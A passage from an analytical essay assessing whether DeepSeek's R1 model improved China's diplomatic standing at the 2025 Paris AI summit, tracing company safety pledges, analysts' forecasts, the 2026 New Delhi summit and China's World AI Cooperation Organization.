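This was probably the most direct use of DeepSeek's example in Chinese diplomacy at the summit, though Fu spoke as an academic rather than for the government, and she may not have brought up the company herself. Zhao's South China Morning Post article, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, ran under a summary that said Fu praised open models "like DeepSeek". Neither Fu's opinion piece nor *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Tsinghua centre she leads, names DeepSeek. The BBC attributes the comparison with ChatGPT to Bengio.

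Regardless of who brought up DeepSeek, it made Fu's argument more persuasive. Wu Zhaohui had defended open release at Bletchley in 2023, when Chinese models were weaker and foreign listeners had less reason to care. In Paris, Bengio, a prominent critic of open release, accepted part of the case with a Chinese model as the example. This is better evidence of an effect than informal conversations, although Bengio's overall view didn't change and there is no sign that any government changed its policy as a result.

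China's leaders have since promoted open models too. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* partly credits the policy's appeal to DeepSeek, whose open release, followed by Alibaba's, put Chinese technology into use around the world. Most of that growth in use came after the Paris summit.

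### Company pledges and Liang's absence

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Zhipu AI in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in time for the summit. Geopolitechs reported that the organisers added the new names to the official website two days before the summit, without an announcement. The American companies Nvidia and Magic also joined. R1 probably did not prompt the Chinese signatures, because Chinese companies had already been approached about the commitments before the Seoul summit in May 2024.

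DeepSeek did not join, but it had signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, on 24 December 2024, along with 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. An industry alliance that works closely with CAICT organised the pledge. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support safety research. CAICT asked them to report on their progress by 15 March 2025.

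Singer thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese pledge because the two were so similar, sometimes with identical wording. Both are voluntary. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments require companies to define unacceptable levels of risk and decide what they will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese pledge puts less weight on such limits and more on data security, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

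DeepSeek signed the pledge four weeks before it released R1, so it was not responding to sudden fame or trying to reassure the delegates in Paris. It did not sign the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA relaunched in July 2025. AI Frontiers pointed out the omission but gave no reason for it. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

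DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also stayed away from the summit, despite being invited. One Chinese report said he attended, but the Global Times reported that he did not. The Global Times is more likely to be right, because it was eager to show how well DeepSeek had been received in Paris and would almost certainly have mentioned its founder's attendance. Geopolitechs also did not mention him when it described the Chinese companies that took part. Liang did accept invitations in China, meeting both Premier Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after R1's release, according to Singer and colleagues.

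## How analysts read China's position, and how the readings have held up

### The case that DeepSeek raised China's credibility

The boldest claims about DeepSeek's diplomatic effect date from the days before the summit. In the BBC's *World leaders set to vie for AI domination at Paris summit*, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall said that "DeepSeek made everybody realise that China is a force to be reckoned with". She concluded that countries didn't have to go along with the big companies on America's West Coast and that the world needed a global dialogue. Hall had no obvious stake in DeepSeek, although its R1 model suited her case for that dialogue. She was describing the attention China had gained and did not predict how other governments would treat it in Paris.

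Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge told the BBC that there was "a vacuum for global leadership on AI". She did not mention China, and the BBC went on to describe Europe's own hopes of leading. The BBC's reporter made a bolder forecast about access, expecting the Chinese to be "guests of honour". This relied on reports that Ding Xuexiang would lead the delegation and rumours that Liang Wenfeng might join him, but neither man came.

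Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said shortly before the summit that DeepSeek "changes things on a geopolitical scale", though he thought people had exaggerated how cheap its models were. He runs a competitor, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's engineering. He also had a reason to stress its geopolitical importance, because companies like his can benefit when governments see AI as a race with China. He did not say that this geopolitical change would help Chinese diplomats.

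Xue Lan made the most specific claim. According to the Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025), published the day before the summit, he said that DeepSeek's rise enhanced China's role there. He argued that DeepSeek had broken the monopoly of a few large companies and made AI affordable for more countries, and that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI had fallen short, which made China's long-standing call for cooperation more compelling. Xue had an interest in this reading, since he directs the Tsinghua institute that co-hosted CnAISDA's launch and was due to speak at another Chinese side event two days later. The state-run newspaper also reprinted Hall's and Neff's remarks from the BBC, so their appearance there adds no further support.

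Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment four months after the summit, had less reason to flatter Beijing. They thought R1 had confirmed that China's most advanced models were globally competitive, so Western companies and security analysts needed to understand how China handles AI safety. This is again a claim about attention to China. They credited CnAISDA for China's access to international conversations about AI governance.

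The combined argument of these remarks is that R1 showed a Chinese company could come close to the best American products, so foreign governments could no longer treat China as a distant follower. Because governments listen to leading AI powers when they discuss rules, Chinese officials would then get a better hearing in Paris. Hall, Hassabis and the Carnegie paper supported the claim about China's new reputation, but only Xue and the BBC's reporter applied it to the summit. The expectation of a better hearing is the weakest part, because a government that starts to take China seriously may decide to compete with it or keep it out.

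### Rivalry and restrictions

France chose to compete, announcing €109 billion of investment in data centres and other infrastructure as the summit opened. Semafor's *Paris hosts AI summit as France looks to challenge US dominance* (2025) described this as an attempt to seize "the DeepSeek moment", but Macron presented the money as France's answer to Stargate, a $500 billion American project. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies transatlantic relations, noted that he named both the United States and China as Europe's main competitors but was more open to the Americans. If R1 influenced Macron, it probably encouraged him to invest in French AI more than to work with Beijing.

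Officials in several countries also tried to restrict DeepSeek's app. In March 2025 Pajot listed attempts to ban it in Australia, South Korea, the United States, Italy and Taiwan. The app reportedly collected personal data and stored it in China, where the intelligence law entitles the government to see it. According to experts Pajot cited, the app did not always encrypt the data it sent, and the security firm Wiz found a leak that exposed users' queries. New America's *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025) reported before the summit that European regulators had blocked or scrutinised the chatbot over privacy, and that the US senator Josh Hawley had proposed making its use a crime. Trump, however, told reporters on 7 February that DeepSeek was not a national security threat and that he expected the United States to benefit from cheaper AI.

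These measures damaged trust in a Chinese product, but it is less clear that they hurt the Chinese government. Banning the app does not stop anyone from running R1's weights on their own computers, and there is no sign that any government used the privacy complaints to exclude Chinese officials from a meeting.

Before the summit, DigiChina warned of continued opposition to China in AI safety meetings, partly because of DeepSeek. The forecast has held up in that the network of safety institutes still had not admitted China by July 2026. But China was outside the network before R1 came out, so DeepSeek may have had little to do with China's absence.

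Bans on DeepSeek and funding for its rivals suggest that R1 attracted attention, and someone who thinks it helped China could fairly cite them. They don't show that it improved China's access, because the known reactions to DeepSeek were mostly defensive.

### Accounts written after the summit

Geopolitechs published a first-hand account of several side events that drew on conversations with Chinese participants, some of them private. It described China's government delegation as "quite low-key". Vance's criticism of European regulation shocked some of the Chinese attendees, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. A few speculated that the split might bring China and the EU closer together, but most doubted it because of deep ideological and policy differences. Their view of China's access was modest, even though they had good reason to hope for more. The account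 never mentions DeepSeek. It reports that Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of France's new Sustainable AI Alliance, but companies of their size hardly needed DeepSeek's R1 to be welcome.

Laura Caroli's analysis for CSIS does not mention DeepSeek either. She attributes the outcome to American and British objections to the declaration and to Macron's wish to present France as Europe's AI leader. She describes China as a signatory, the founder of a new safety body and the likely target of Vance's warning. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) is mostly about Europe. It appeared more than two weeks after the summit but names Ding as China's representative instead of Zhang Guoqing, who attended, so China's delegation may not have made a strong impression. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025), a Politico newsletter, describes a new era in which countries,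 especially the United States, compete to build up their own AI industries.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher, was more favourable to China in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. He took DeepSeek's success as evidence of "rapid strides" in Chinese AI and noted that Chinese experts had come to Paris to call for cooperation on AI's risks. But he expected geopolitics to make such cooperation difficult, and suggested that a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might mediate. He also cited a Times report that Washington wanted the declaration to avoid existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. None of these post-summit accounts mentions a comparable demand from Beijing, which is weak evidence against Chinese influence on the text.

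Sceptics argue that American, British and French decisions explain what happened in Paris, and that people who followed the summit closely could describe it without mentioning DeepSeek. R1 may still have made a difference. Caroli was explaining a declaration and a series of speeches, and neither would contain much evidence if R1 had made delegates take Chinese speakers more seriously. If Zhang Linghan was right that DeepSeek dominated informal conversation, the post-summit accounts left out something that many participants were talking about.

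Forecasts were generally more favourable to China than later accounts, with some exceptions. DigiChina was wary before the summit, and Chatham House asked at the time whether Britain and the EU could lead on AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Carnegie still rated Chinese AI highly afterwards. None of these observers published both a forecast and a later assessment, so the gap may reflect disagreement between observers rather than anyone changing their mind.

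When the BBC's reporter and Xue spoke, DeepSeek was the main AI story, and negotiators were still working on a text that they expected both China and the United States to sign, according to a Reuters report that the Global Times cited. A week later, the main story had also changed, to the refusals to sign and Vance's speech. Even without that change, the "guests of honour" forecast overstated China's role. Zhang Guoqing met Macron, but India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the summit.

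### The New Delhi summit

India held the next summit in February 2026, after a year in which Chinese companies released many more models. If Paris had permanently raised China's position, one might expect to see some sign of it there.

At the 2026 New Delhi summit, China again signed the closing declaration, and this time the United States and the United Kingdom did too. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as signatories. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 countries and organisations, probably because a few joined late. Australia, Italy, South Korea and the United States are all on the embassy's list, so hostility to DeepSeek's app did not stop them from signing the same text as China.

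China therefore lost the advantage that Washington's refusal had given it in Paris. The New Delhi text also suits American preferences better than the Paris declaration did. It calls nearly every initiative it mentions voluntary, praises "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and never refers to the United Nations. The wording on open models also became weaker. The Paris signatories had favoured solutions "focusing on open AI models", whereas those in New Delhi mentioned open-source applications "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate". This change would be odd if China's open models had won over governments in the meantime.

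China also sent a more junior delegation to the India summit. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led it, according to Nanda and Joshi (2026) in *China Monitor*. This returned China to the level of representation it had at Bletchley. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* counted delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state, so the summit's size does not explain the lower rank.

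China's decision to send only a vice minister to the New Delhi summit probably had little to do with Chinese AI. The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year, and relations between China and India were only beginning to recover. In NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*, India's consul general in Shanghai attributed China's attendance to better relations since Modi's visit to Tianjin the previous August. India also did not want to give China a leading role. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, summed up India's pitch as a future for AI not written only in Washington and Beijing. But Xi's good relations with Macron could likewise explain why China sent a vice premier to Paris.

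### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious step since Paris has been to found its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, at the World AI Conference in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more signed at the end of that month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

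WAICO is better evidence of Chinese influence than anything in the Paris declaration, because it would not exist if China had not wanted it. How much influence it shows depends on which countries joined. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela would probably have joined almost any Chinese alternative to Western institutions. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Brazil and Indonesia as founders. They had more of a choice, so their signatures are stronger evidence of Chinese influence.

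Policy experts convened by the Brookings Institution a week after the signing were unimpressed. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The remark about Africa seems unfair, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted ten African signatories, about a third of the total. The complaint about commitments is harder to dismiss. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about a thousand a year for all of them together.

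Some participants suggested that China had done more to build up other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises. This is plausible because a university or a ministry can start using a free model the day it comes out, without waiting for a new organisation to hire staff. But the discussion was anonymous, so readers can't tell who held this view or what they knew about those countries. Brookings also discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors, although it states that donations don't affect its findings.

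DeepSeek seems to deserve little credit for WAICO itself. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi launched that initiative 15 months before R1. China's exclusion from Western-led networks may also explain WAICO. Chinese experts quoted by Geopolitechs after the Paris summit worried that this exclusion might push China to set up its own system of AI governance in opposition to the West, and WAICO partly fits that description. If they were right, WAICO reflects China's lack of access to those networks as much as its influence.

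DeepSeek probably mattered more to how China promoted the organisation. TNW reported that at a UN meeting in Geneva a week before the signing, Beijing presented low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality in AI. China had already been making this argument before R1 made it more convincing.

### DeepSeek, later models and American policy

By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was only one of several reasons to take Chinese AI seriously. Even in March 2025, Pajot listed models from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot AI whose makers claimed to match or beat American ones in some areas. A government that adopted a Chinese model in 2026 was choosing among several companies' models, most of them released long after the Paris summit. R1 made foreigners notice China's AI industry sooner, but it would have kept improving without R1.

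American policy also made Chinese models more attractive. Tanner and colleagues reported that several firms were turning to them where American products were less accessible or affordable. Washington's own group of partners, Pax Silica, aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. But according to the Brookings participants, many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Such doubts give a country a reason to stay on good terms with China, whether or not it cared about DeepSeek. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

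China's advantage in open models may not last. The same participants saw commercial pressure moving Chinese companies towards a mix of open and closed releases. If that continues, Beijing will find it harder to present Chinese AI as a public good.
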